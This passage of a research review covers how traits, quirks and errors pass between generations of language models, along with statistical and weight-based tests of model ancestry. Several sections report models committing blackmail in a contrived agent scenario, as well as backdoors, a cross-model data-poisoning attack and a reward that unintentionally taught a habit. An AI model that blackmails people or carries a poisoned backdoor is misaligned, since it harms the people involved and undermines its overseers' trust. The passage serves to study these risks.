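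Guo and colleagues found a similar convergence in chains of ten language models. They started one chain of LLaMA-2-7B models with 50,000 ordinary passages and another with 50,000 artificially regular ones, and trained every generation from the same base model. They measured how consistently similar meanings went with similar grammatical forms. The two chains started at 0.41 and 0.52 and ended at 0.31 and 0.33, so most of the difference due to the starting data disappeared. However, Guo and colleagues changed the whole starting corpus, not a small part of it, and a different measure might have shown a longer-lasting difference.

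### Traits that appear openly in the text

Most text that models write for other models contains more than numbers. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained chains of models on text in which the trait could appear openly. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They tested seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism, a mystical tone called "bliss", and reckless financial advice. The models wrote either answers to people seeking advice or free-form documents. Each new generation again started from the original model. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each model's answers showed the trait, from 1 to 100.

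The traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough examples, bliss stayed at a roughly constant level for 20 generations in Qwen3-4B. It seems to have lasted better than the owl preference, despite using far fewer examples per generation. But the two results are not directly comparable, because bliss was measured by rating tone and the owl preference by counting owl answers.

Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if, in generation four or later, its score was at least 15 points above the first model's. This happened in 12 of 270 chains trained on documents. In the chains trained on advice, a small change could reverse the outcome. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation.

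The researchers then reran chains in which a trait had grown. When they kept the first model and changed only the random seeds for later generations, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts. When they retrained the first model as well, it grew in 1 of 170. Models with a growing trait also tended to become incoherent. In one chain, the answers became little more than strings of lucky emojis.

These experiments used small datasets and LoRA, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. As in the owl experiment, the source was a small set of fine-tuning examples rather than early pretraining data. But they covered many more settings, and in most of them, having each model train the next did not by itself make a trait stronger.

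### When a trait grows

Preference training was different. Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each generation also started from the latest model's weights, bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly changed. The answers stayed fairly coherent, but their sentences became much shorter.

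A simple model helps explain the difference. Let x be how much more of the trait the latest model has than the original, and suppose that preference training adds a fraction c of that difference to the model it starts from. Then

- starting from the latest model: next x = x + cx
- starting from the original model: next x = cx

With c = 0.5 and a starting difference of 10 points, the first rule gives 15, 22.5 and 33.8 points over three generations, and the second gives 5, 2.5 and 1.25. Real training is less regular than these rules, but restarting from the original model prevented growth in nearly all the experiments.

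Roe and colleagues found no significant growth in the trait when they repeatedly trained one model on its own documents, continuing from the latest weights each time. The risk seems to come from combining inherited weights with training that keeps rewarding the same tendency. A company could create that combination by repeatedly updating a chatbot on users' preferences, if users consistently prefer flattering answers.

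Models in real lineages also train on human text, which can strengthen or weaken a trait. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 20 generations in which each model trained on a growing pool of human and generated posts. For each generation they picked one of four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. The political leaning of the human posts determined whether the models' bias grew, shrank or reversed. The owl lineages contained no new human text, so a trait may decay at a different rate when the training set includes it.

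### Why rare content can vanish while a trait remains

Earlier research on such chains focused on what they lose. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models first lose improbable content, then converge on a narrow range of outputs. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text generated by the previous one. The models became worse at predicting the original text, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of it.

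Sampling alone can cause the loss. If an item has probability q of appearing in each generated text, the chance that it is missing from all M texts is

(1 − q)^M ≈ e^(−qM)

An item expected to appear once in a dataset (qM = 1) has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. Suppose that each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly and has no other source of information. An item that fails to appear in one generation then can't reappear in later ones. Over ten generations, the chance of losing an item expected to appear once in the first dataset rises to about 84%. The chance is about 18% for an item expected to appear ten times and negligible for one expected to appear 100 times.

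The owl preference slightly changes the probabilities of numbers across thousands of sequences, so losing a few sequences makes little difference. The word "owl" never appears in the students' training data, but each fresh copy of Qwen already contains the concept of an owl. By contrast, if only the first model in a chain has learned an obscure fact, later models can learn it only if an earlier model happens to output it, or if they train on that model's soft labels for closely related text.

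Larger language models also lose rare content. Guo and colleagues found that after ten generations, the rarest quarter of the sentence constructions they tracked had kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter had kept 88%. The models were replacing "wrung" with "wringed" by the third generation, but "went" mostly survived to the tenth. The researchers generated text with settings that exclude the least probable words, which probably sped up the loss.

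An overall count can miss this kind of change. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators partly on their predecessors' pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level.

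How serious model collapse is in practice depends on whether the original data is kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur when generated text accumulates alongside real text instead of replacing it. *Position* (2025) finds eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, some of which conflict, and argues that researchers and the press have oversimplified the threat. If the original data is kept, each new model trains directly on any small early source in it, so the source's influence on a later model is not evidence that an earlier model passed anything down.

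Backdoors may behave more like rare facts than like the owl preference, because they affect the output only when a trigger appears. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers that almost always refused requests containing a trigger. Students trained on text the teachers wrote inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on soft labels could inherit substantially more. But behaviour associated with benchmark tests passed to students even through number sequences. The study covered only one step of distillation, but a student that inherits little of a backdoor has little of it to pass on to the next model.

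## Are the quirks of released models inherited or learned again?

In the experiments so far, researchers planted a trait and then looked for it in later models. With released models, they have to start from a quirk that successive models share and work out where it came from. Copying weights, training on text generated by an earlier model, and reusing the same data source can each produce the same quirk, so telling them apart requires training records or new training runs.

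OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) uses the company's own records to trace a habit of its models. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it. During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage the personality had favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

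The habit spread to responses without the personality. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy option, mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's SFT data. OpenAI describes a loop in which one round of training rewards a phrase and the next round trains on the resulting text. This is good evidence that a model can inherit a quirk through its predecessor's outputs. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found and removed the reward, so the same reward could have taught the habit again. OpenAI reports no version of GPT-5.5 trained without the goblin examples, so it is unclear how much the reused text mattered. The habit also originated from a reward late in training, not from a small body of early text.

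### Changing the teacher but not the prompts

Google DeepMind's post *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* found that Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT behaved much like the finished models on a range of safety tests. One reader asked how much of that behaviour came from each stage, which the comparison could not show. Josh Engels and Neel Nanda later ran new training to find where some of Gemini's quirks come from, and reported the results in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026).

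The new experiments examined three "hereditary traits", which Gemini has after SFT and some other models lack:

- **Date confusion.** The model doubts that the year is really 2026 when asked to summarize documents from that year. The test has 800 prompts.
- **Negative emotion.** The model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. Another model rates the intensity from 0 to 10.
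- **Blackmail.** In a highly contrived scenario, an AI agent finds compromising information about someone and can use it as leverage.

The student was Gemini 3 Flash straight after pretraining. For comparison, the team used Olmo 3, which does not show the traits after its own SFT. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and varied only which model wrote the responses. The original responses came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The team generated three more sets with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

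Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not when it trained on the original responses. When it trained on the Kimi and GLM responses, its scores also moved towards its teacher's. Every run used the same prompts and starting weights, so the difference came from the teacher's responses.

To find the responses that mattered, the team then selected the 734 prompts (7.3%) where either set of responses mentioned a date, for date confusion, and the 540 (5.4%) where either set included roleplay, for blackmail. For each trait, they trained students on four versions of the data and found the same pattern of results.

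| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's original ones | Present |
| Olmo's original ones | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Present |
| None (prompts dropped) | Olmo's original ones | Absent |

Using a different teacher for a twentieth of the prompts could therefore remove blackmail, but dropping those prompts had almost no effect. Because the trait survived without the selected sets, Google DeepMind goes too far in calling them necessary as well as sufficient. The other Gemini responses were enough to produce the trait, and the replacement responses overrode their effect.

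Comparing a model with its counterfactual twin can miss the source of a behaviour when many parts of the dataset can each produce it, because removing any one part may change nothing. Gemini's responses as a whole clearly caused the trait, but a twin trained without the 734 date responses would still doubt the date, so by that test those responses had no lasting effect.

Blackmail was easier to transmit than date confusion. When the team mixed the two sets of responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Blackmail seemed to need a smaller share, though its results were noisier. It rose even when the team used Gemini's responses for only 89 prompts, or 0.89% of the SFT data. These were prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, for which at least one of the two responses contained a refusal. The student trained on this data in its last stage of training, so the experiment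 tests a small but recent source, and only one step from teacher to student.

### What the student might be learning

Google DeepMind began with seven possible explanations for why filtering fails. In three of them, the cause lies outside the teacher's responses. Pretraining might instil the trait regardless of the SFT that follows, the SFT prompts might give the model no guidance on situations like the test, or certain prompts might provoke odd behaviour regardless of which model answers them. None of these explains date confusion or blackmail, because changing the responses while keeping the same prompts removed both.

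The remaining four concern what a student picks up from the text:

- It may generalize from mild examples that a filter misses.
- It may acquire the trait through subliminal learning.
- It may infer what sort of assistant would write such responses and adopt that assistant's other habits.
- It may learn that it is Gemini and behave as pretraining text led it to expect Gemini to behave.

The team treats its results as evidence against subliminal learning because the teacher and student had different starting weights. This evidence is weak, since Tang and colleagues found some transfer between Pythia models with different starting weights. The student also doubted the date less often than its teacher but committed blackmail more often, which is harder to explain by simple copying of any kind. The three traits responded differently to the same changes, so a single "Gemini" personality is unlikely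 to explain all of them.

Negative emotion fits the account least well. It fell when the team replaced Gemini's SFT prompts with Olmo's, but with Olmo's prompts the choice of teacher made no significant difference. Gemini 3 Flash also scored higher than Olmo after both had trained on Olmo's data. Some of the trait therefore seems to come from pretraining, through the copied weights, and some from Gemini's own SFT data. The team did not establish whether the SFT data contributed because it contained frustrating exchanges or because it lacked relevant examples.

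### Public models show the same resistance to filtering

Gemini's training data is private, so Conmy (2026) repeated the work with public models in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*. Each student model came from a different model family than its teacher and was trained with LoRA on responses to 20,000 of Olmo's prompts.

Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that committed blackmail in nearly every trial, passed some of this behaviour to Nvidia's 120-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Super. Training on Gemma's responses raised Nemotron's blackmail rate from 4.7% to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 roleplay prompts, which made up 4.2% of the data, left the rate at 26.2%, but keeping them and replacing Gemma's responses with ones from Qwen3.5-9B cut it to 8.7%. Two smaller models trained on Gemma's responses acquired almost no blackmail, and one of them, a Llama model with 3 billion weights, could barely follow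 the scenario.

Censorship transferred even more readily. Qwen3.5-9B denied about 44% of documented facts on subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen protests. A filter flagged only four of 20,000 responses as sensitive about China and removed them. A Llama student trained on the rest denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from another model lowered the rate to about 5%. Early follow-up work suggests that responses about general politics might carry the bias, so the transfer may have an ordinary explanation.

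Conmy also found that negative emotion passed from Gemma 3 27B to a Qwen student, whereas the teacher had made little difference in the Gemini experiment. The student's average score for negative emotion was 0.68 out of 10 after a filter removed 1,011 responses, and 0.63 after a stricter filter removed 1,988. Both scores were higher than that of a control taught by Llama, though most of the negative expressions were mild. In a further test, Conmy removed every response that named Google, Gemma or a related product. The student no longer identified itself as Gemma but was just as negative, so the trait did not depend on that identity in this case.

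Date confusion has the least outside support of the traits. Conmy found no sign of it in several Gemma and Gemini models, but his test may have been too weak, since these included Gemini 3 Flash. A reader who commented on the Google DeepMind post found that two Gemma models did question the date, though not much more often than a Qwen model. Pretraining text that ends before 2026 could cause date confusion in any model, so two models can share the trait without either having learned it from the other. Only the teacher swap shows that Gemini's responses added to it.

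### Removing the documents judged most responsible

Filters based on a subject or a keyword might be too crude. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, tried to identify the individual documents responsible. They fine-tuned the mid-trained checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its SFT data. They chose seven behaviours that changed during this training, including bold formatting, a liberal political lean, refusal, and telling users that their feelings are valid.

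The researchers used four methods to score how much each example was likely to contribute to each behaviour. They had another language model judge the examples, and they used a probe, which is a simple classifier, to look for the behaviour in the model's internal activations. They also compared how SFT had shifted the activations on each example with how it had shifted them on test questions. The fourth method used gradients to estimate each example's influence. The researchers then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and trained again.

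For most behaviours, removing the training examples judged most responsible reduced the behaviour no more than removing the same number at random. For example, removing the top 10% did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Refusal was the main exception. It fell after filtering, and returned when the researchers added examples of the removed kind to the training data of a model otherwise trained only on coding problems.

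The methods did work on a test with a known answer. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mixture made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They then had each method choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method of choosing | Harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
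| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradient estimate | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judgment by another model | 5,837 | 0.0% |

This control shows that the better methods can recognize a distinctive source that makes up half the data, but it doesn't show that they could find one that makes up 1%, or that removing such a source would change the behaviour.

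Filtering most likely failed because Olmo had learned most of these behaviours before SFT began. Its mid-training data included the Tulu 3 instructions, which its developers reused in building the SFT data. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the behaviours, though not refusal. Filtering only the SFT data can't remove what the model has already learned from the same material. When Rosser and Lee started from the checkpoint before mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, particularly for the remarks about feelings. In this lineage, copied weights and repeated use of one source both seem to contribute to the behaviours.

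One commenter on the post called the title misleading, and the person who replied conceded that the findings do not apply to filtering pretraining data. Filtering at that stage can work for specific knowledge, as the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues showed.

Another commenter questioned the result for bold type. The researchers had stripped the bold markers from their training examples without making bold answers rarer. In the commenter's quick replication, removing the markers from the right examples did make bold answers rarer, and the model already used bold in 69% of its answers before SFT, not the 29% originally measured. If the higher figure is right, SFT added much less bold for a filter to prevent. The fine-tuned model was also a rough stand-in for a finished assistant, since only 49% of its responses were usable, compared with 98% for the released Olmo.

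An attacker could exploit the weakness of filters. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapts subliminal learning into a poisoning attack that works across different models. Filtering failed even when the defender knew exactly how the attacker had poisoned the data. Conmy doubts that the poisoned text was as free of meaning as it seemed, because a filter might overlook ordinary associations, such as the one between London and rain. If so, the attack would be an extreme case of generalizing from mild examples, which is also one of the explanations for the Gemini results.

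### A nonsense phrase in model after model

People produced the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by accident at least twice, so even an odd phrase can have more than one origin. Two models still seem less likely to invent the same odd phrase than the same habit, which makes the phrase the better tracer. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it first to scans of two 1950s papers, where software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. It appeared again in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* had earlier reported the scanning explanation as speculation by Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates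 research fraud.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by having them continue snippets from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a test of one GPT-3.5 model, the 17 most probable continuations all contained it. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 still had the error. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as the most likely source.

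Claude is the best evidence here that a model can learn the same error again, because Anthropic and OpenAI are separate companies. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* notes that many developers train on Common Crawl, which could explain why both companies' models have the phrase. The evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI's later models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, learned the phrase again from such data or inherited it through copied weights or generated text.

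Later models may also have learned the phrase from other sources. By April 2025 it had appeared in 22 papers, and people had been discussing it online since at least November 2022, so a newer model could have learned it partly from articles exposing the mistake.

The timing is also less certain than it looks. GPT-2 was far smaller than GPT-3 and trained on different data. The Hubble experiments showed that smaller models need more copies of a text to memorize it, so GPT-2's failure to produce the phrase does not prove that its training data lacked it. The source was certainly tiny, but nobody outside the companies knows when in training it appeared, and no one has trained an otherwise identical model without it.

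### Odd words in a shared vocabulary

Some quirks pass between models that share neither weights nor generated text, because developers reuse a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A developer builds the tokenizer's vocabulary before pretraining, often from a separate, smaller sample of text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of adjacent tokens into a new one. A string can therefore get its own token if a handful of web pages repeat it often enough. If that string then rarely appears in the model's training data, the model does not learn how to use the token, and prompts containing it can produce garbled or unrelated text.

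The best-known example is the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", which came to light in early 2023. Rumbelow and Watkins, in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, point out that all the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models share one vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces some of the odd tokens to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members post successive numbers, and others to the page code of an online shop. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* suggested that the members' usernames cause trouble because they were common in the text used for the tokenizer, but later filters removed most of the members' comments from the training data.

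Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched many models for such tokens. When a model has separate weights for reading and writing tokens, the reading weights of a token that never appears in training stay near their small starting values or shrink towards zero. The researchers used signs like this to pick the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, then prompted the model to repeat each of these tokens. They confirmed a token as faulty if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

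| Model | Source of its vocabulary | Faulty tokens, of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | Reused from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | Reused from GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from its own training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | Reused from GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

The models that reused a vocabulary had more faulty tokens than the models it was made for. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but was not among the confirmed failures in GPT-2. GPT-J and Phi-2 inherited the token with the vocabulary, but each was trained independently on its own data, which apparently gave it even less chance to learn the token than GPT-2 had.

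The same thing happened with OpenAI's next vocabulary, cl100k, which it made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Qwen and Llama 3 both extend it, and Land and Bartolo found that the fragment " ForCanBeConverted" failed in both families.

A shared odd token can also result from collecting the same text twice. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* describes GPT-4 writing "jndl" or "JDL" when told to repeat " davidjl". The string may come from a member of r/counting with 163,477 posts. Willison presumes that the token dates from the time of GPT-2, but GPT-4 uses a newer vocabulary, which OpenAI may have built from text that included the same forum.

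The answer is more exact for StarCoder2, an open model for code, because its developers published its tokenizer's training data. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to one document that demonstrates the maximum length of Java variable names by repeating a string of mock Latin. Several Swiss German tokens came from a single file of word-game solutions sorted by dialect.

These are the smallest and earliest sources in this section, since each is a single document that affected the tokenizer's vocabulary before the model's training began. The effect is also unusually easy to verify, because anyone with the tokenizer's data can rebuild the vocabulary without the document and check whether the tokens disappear. This takes far less compute than training a second model for comparison.

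A model can inherit such a token without inheriting the fault. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) compared models that use the same tokenizer. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 shared 1,827 faulty tokens, a similarity of 65%, while the figure for Llama 2 chat models was 34%. Whether a token malfunctions depends on the model's size and training as well as its vocabulary. When two models fail on the same strange word, the most likely reason is therefore that they share a vocabulary file, which is little evidence that either model trained on the other's text or started from its weights.

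## How can one show that a model descends from another?

Two models can share an odd token, a nonsense phrase or a habit even if neither was built from the other. Random choices in the ancestor's training are better evidence of descent, because an unrelated developer would not reproduce them by accident. These choices include the starting weights and the shuffled order of the documents. A tester can compare weights only if both models are open. If a company offers its model only through a website or an API, the order of the ancestor's training data is the more useful clue.

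### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turned this clue into a statistical test. A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing still shows faintly beneath the new. Language models similarly remember recent training text slightly better than older text, as the forgetting curves described earlier showed. A model fine-tuned from copied weights inherits this pattern. The ancestor's owner can therefore take a random sample of training passages, measure the probability that a suspect model gives each one, and check whether later passages tend to be more probable:

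statistic = rank correlation of log P(xᵢ) with tᵢ

Here P(xᵢ) is the probability the suspect model assigns to passage i, and tᵢ is the passage's position in the ancestor's training. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of two lists. It is 1 if the orders are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Most of the variation in probability has nothing to do with training order, since a legal disclaimer is easier to predict than a poem. The researchers therefore divide by the probability from a reference model that is known to be independent of the ancestor's training run:

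statistic = rank correlation of log [P(xᵢ) / P_ref(xᵢ)] with tᵢ

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the reference model. When a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights was tested on 20 million tokens of its own training data, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference. It fell to 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and to 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a Pythia model of the same size trained on nearly the same data in a different order.

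The p-value is valid because the owner shuffled the data. If the suspect is unrelated to the ancestor, the shuffle had no influence on its probabilities, and any other order of the passages was just as likely. The correlation with the true order should then look like the correlation with a random one. The owner could reshuffle the list many times and calculate

p = (1 + reshuffled orders with at least as high a correlation) / (1 + number of reshuffles)

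With 999 reshuffles, the true order would beat all the others by luck only once in 1,000 tests. In practice, the researchers skip the reshuffling and convert the correlation r over n passages to a t-value, whose distribution under chance is known:

t = r × √[(n − 2) / (1 − r²)]

Suppose the correlation is 0.02 over 100,000 passages. Then t is about 6.3, and the one-sided p-value is about 10⁻¹⁰. The same correlation over 1,000 passages would give a t of 0.63 and a p-value of 0.26. Individual passages are almost uninformative, since someone who picked two at random and guessed that the higher-scoring one came later would be right only about 50.7% of the time.

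This reasoning assumes nothing about the suspect model's training data. A model trained on the same documents in a different order should show no correlation, so this approach avoids the main difficulty with shared quirks. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested six models not trained in either of Pythia's two data orders, every p-value was above 0.1.

A match shows that a model depends on the order of the training data, but not necessarily that its weights were copied from another model. Pythia models of different sizes were trained on the same ordered data, so they all match that order although none descends from another. The test also found that a 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, documented as trained on data with duplicates removed, matched the order of the original data instead, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, apparently because the model was mislabelled.

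The owner must also have fixed the order before seeing the suspect model. A dishonest owner could sort documents by the probabilities the suspect model assigns them and present the result as the training order, so an outside judge would need a trustworthy earlier record of the order. Many companies would be reluctant to reveal their training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that they disclose the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia pages.

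### Results on fine-tuned models

The researchers tested 41 public models derived from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. Other developers had made many of them by SFT, preference training or averaging several fine-tuned models. The sample was 100,000 passages of 64 tokens each for Pythia and 1 million or 5 million passages for OLMo.

The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in nearly all cases. The paper's abstract reports six exceptions, but its detailed results show seven, four from Pythia and three from OLMo.

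All four Pythia exceptions have 1.4 billion weights, and small models retain less of their training data. One had a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the other three had p-values between 0.03 and 0.64. Fine-tuning had hidden the ancestry of those three, but it had also greatly reduced their quality. Their loss on pretraining text was 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for the base model, so they gave each token of that text a probability roughly 4 to 13 times lower on average.

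The three OLMo exceptions had p-values between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, which would still be strong evidence. Two of them descend from a model trained on its data more than once, and the researchers had the data order for only the first pass. The researchers give no specific reason for the third, but expect a larger sample would lower all three p-values.

The pattern also survived long continuations of pretraining. The researchers compared a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia checkpoint from step 140,000 with the order of the data before step 70,000. The p-value was 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶, even though the model had meanwhile trained on about 147 billion more tokens. It was weaker in smaller models. For two OLMo models, they tested the final checkpoint against the order of the first pass:

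| Model | Further pretraining | Tokens in the test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 544 billion tokens | 64 million | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 2.3 trillion tokens | 256 million | below 10⁻⁴ |

In all these tests, the same developer continued the same run on similar or repeated data. A new owner who continued pretraining on a very different corpus might erase more of the pattern.

The learning-rate schedule probably matters too. In the OLMo 2 mid-training experiment, early and late documents were almost equally detectable, so the order of documents within such a stage should be much harder to recover.

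When a service returns only text, without probabilities, the tester can estimate a probability by giving the model the start of a passage and recording whether it produces the right next token. For OLMo 7B, one attempt at each of 3 million passages gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The researchers estimated that a test on 64 million tokens would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models at the time.

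### When the owner can only read the output

A model's owner who suspects that a social-media bot runs on a derivative of that model cannot choose the bot's prompts. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed two tests for this situation, one of which needs much more text than the other.

One test looks for phrases of up to eight tokens that a model's text shares with each batch of the ancestor's training data, then checks whether later batches have more matches. When researchers tried it on text from an unmodified Pythia checkpoint, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.002 with 6.4 million. After another 10,000 steps of pretraining, it was 0.044 even with 19.2 million tokens. These results are less favourable than the researchers' description of the test as needing several hundred thousand tokens. The test might help to estimate how much text on a whole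 platform comes from a model, but it could not identify one person's posts.

The other test needs far less text but requires new training. The owner returns to a late checkpoint and repeats the end of the run several times, with the remaining data in a different order each time. If the text came from the original model, it should be more probable under that model than under the retrained copies:

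z = (log-likelihood under the original − average over the copies) / standard deviation over the copies

A test that repeated the last 2% of training gave p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens of text, using models of 3 million weights trained on short children's stories. But the test lost its power once the suspected descendant had been fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as were in the original training data.

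The researchers also tried a version of the test on OLMo 2, for which the Allen Institute had published three checkpoints trained on the same 50 billion tokens in different orders. They generated 640 tokens from one checkpoint and used the other two for comparison. The median p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-weight model and 0.001 for the 7-billion-weight one, but a quarter of the trials with the larger model gave p-values above 0.06. The standard deviation in the formula is very uncertain because it is estimated from only two comparison models.

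### Comparing the weights

If both models are open, their weights give stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models came from independent random starting weights by comparing the hidden units inside each layer. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, does not change what the model computes. In two unrelated models, unit 5 of one is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 5 of the other than to resemble unit 900. Fine-tuning changes the units slightly but leaves them in place.

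One method pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. It then measures how closely the pairing follows the units' original numbering. If a layer had only four units, an unrelated model would match the numbering perfectly by chance once in 24 cases. Real layers have thousands of units, and the method combines the evidence from every layer, so a chance match is much less likely.

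A statistical test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. The p-values for those pairs were below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for a computer's usual number format. One of the models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The test produced no false matches at any of four checkpoints when comparing two OLMo models trained on the same data from different starting weights.

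A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units, so Zhu and colleagues designed another version. Each of these units has two sets of incoming weights. They match one model's units to the other's twice, using one set each time, and check whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling the units changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't affect their agreement. This version has no exact p-value, but its results behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models. It also works on parts of models, and they used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

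Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the pairing step by multiplying the weights that lead into a layer's hidden units by the weights that lead out of them. If P is a shuffle of the units, then

(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in

so the product is the same before and after the shuffle. Training makes part of this product similar in all models of this kind. The researchers subtract that part and compare what is left:

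R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

Here M is the product, tr(M) is the sum of its diagonal entries, d is its width and I is the identity matrix. Among GPT-2-style models with 30 million weights, the score perfectly separated those made by continued pretraining, LoRA, pruning or quantization (storing the weights less precisely) from those trained independently or by distillation. It also correctly identified which three of ten public models were related to LLaMA-2. The number of unrelated models available limits the strength of the evidence from such a comparison. With seven unrelated models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8.

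*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) tests whether weight-based methods can distinguish ancestry from similar training data. One test continues training two base models with different starting weights on the same new corpus. The results of several earlier methods partly reflected the similarity of the training text, while a fingerprint fixed by the random starting weights identified the true descendant. The tests also covered models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B on 5 million to 500 billion tokens.

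Weight comparisons are symmetric, so they reveal a shared ancestor but not which model came first. The training-order test can show which came first, because a finished model cannot reflect the order of later training. Weight comparisons also treat a distilled student with its own starting weights as unrelated to its teacher. This is correct under the narrower definition of a descendant that some researchers use, but it misses influence passed on through generated text.

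### Planted fingerprints and similar answers

A model's owner can prepare for a dispute by planting a fingerprint, such as a secret prompt that makes the model give a fixed, meaningless answer. Anyone who can query a suspected descendant can then check whether the prompt produces the same answer. Such a fingerprint is a harmless backdoor, and the poisoning experiments suggest that a backdoor can survive ordinary post-training if nothing in the later data contradicts it.

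The owner has to change the model before releasing it, so the method cannot help with models that are already public. The prompt must also stay secret, since someone who knows it can train the model to stop giving the expected answer. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey that found no planted mark that reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning.

Comparing answers requires no preparation, but it can be badly misleading. Kuditipudi and colleagues checked a published method that counts how often two models choose the same token. They compared Pythia 1.4B with other models:

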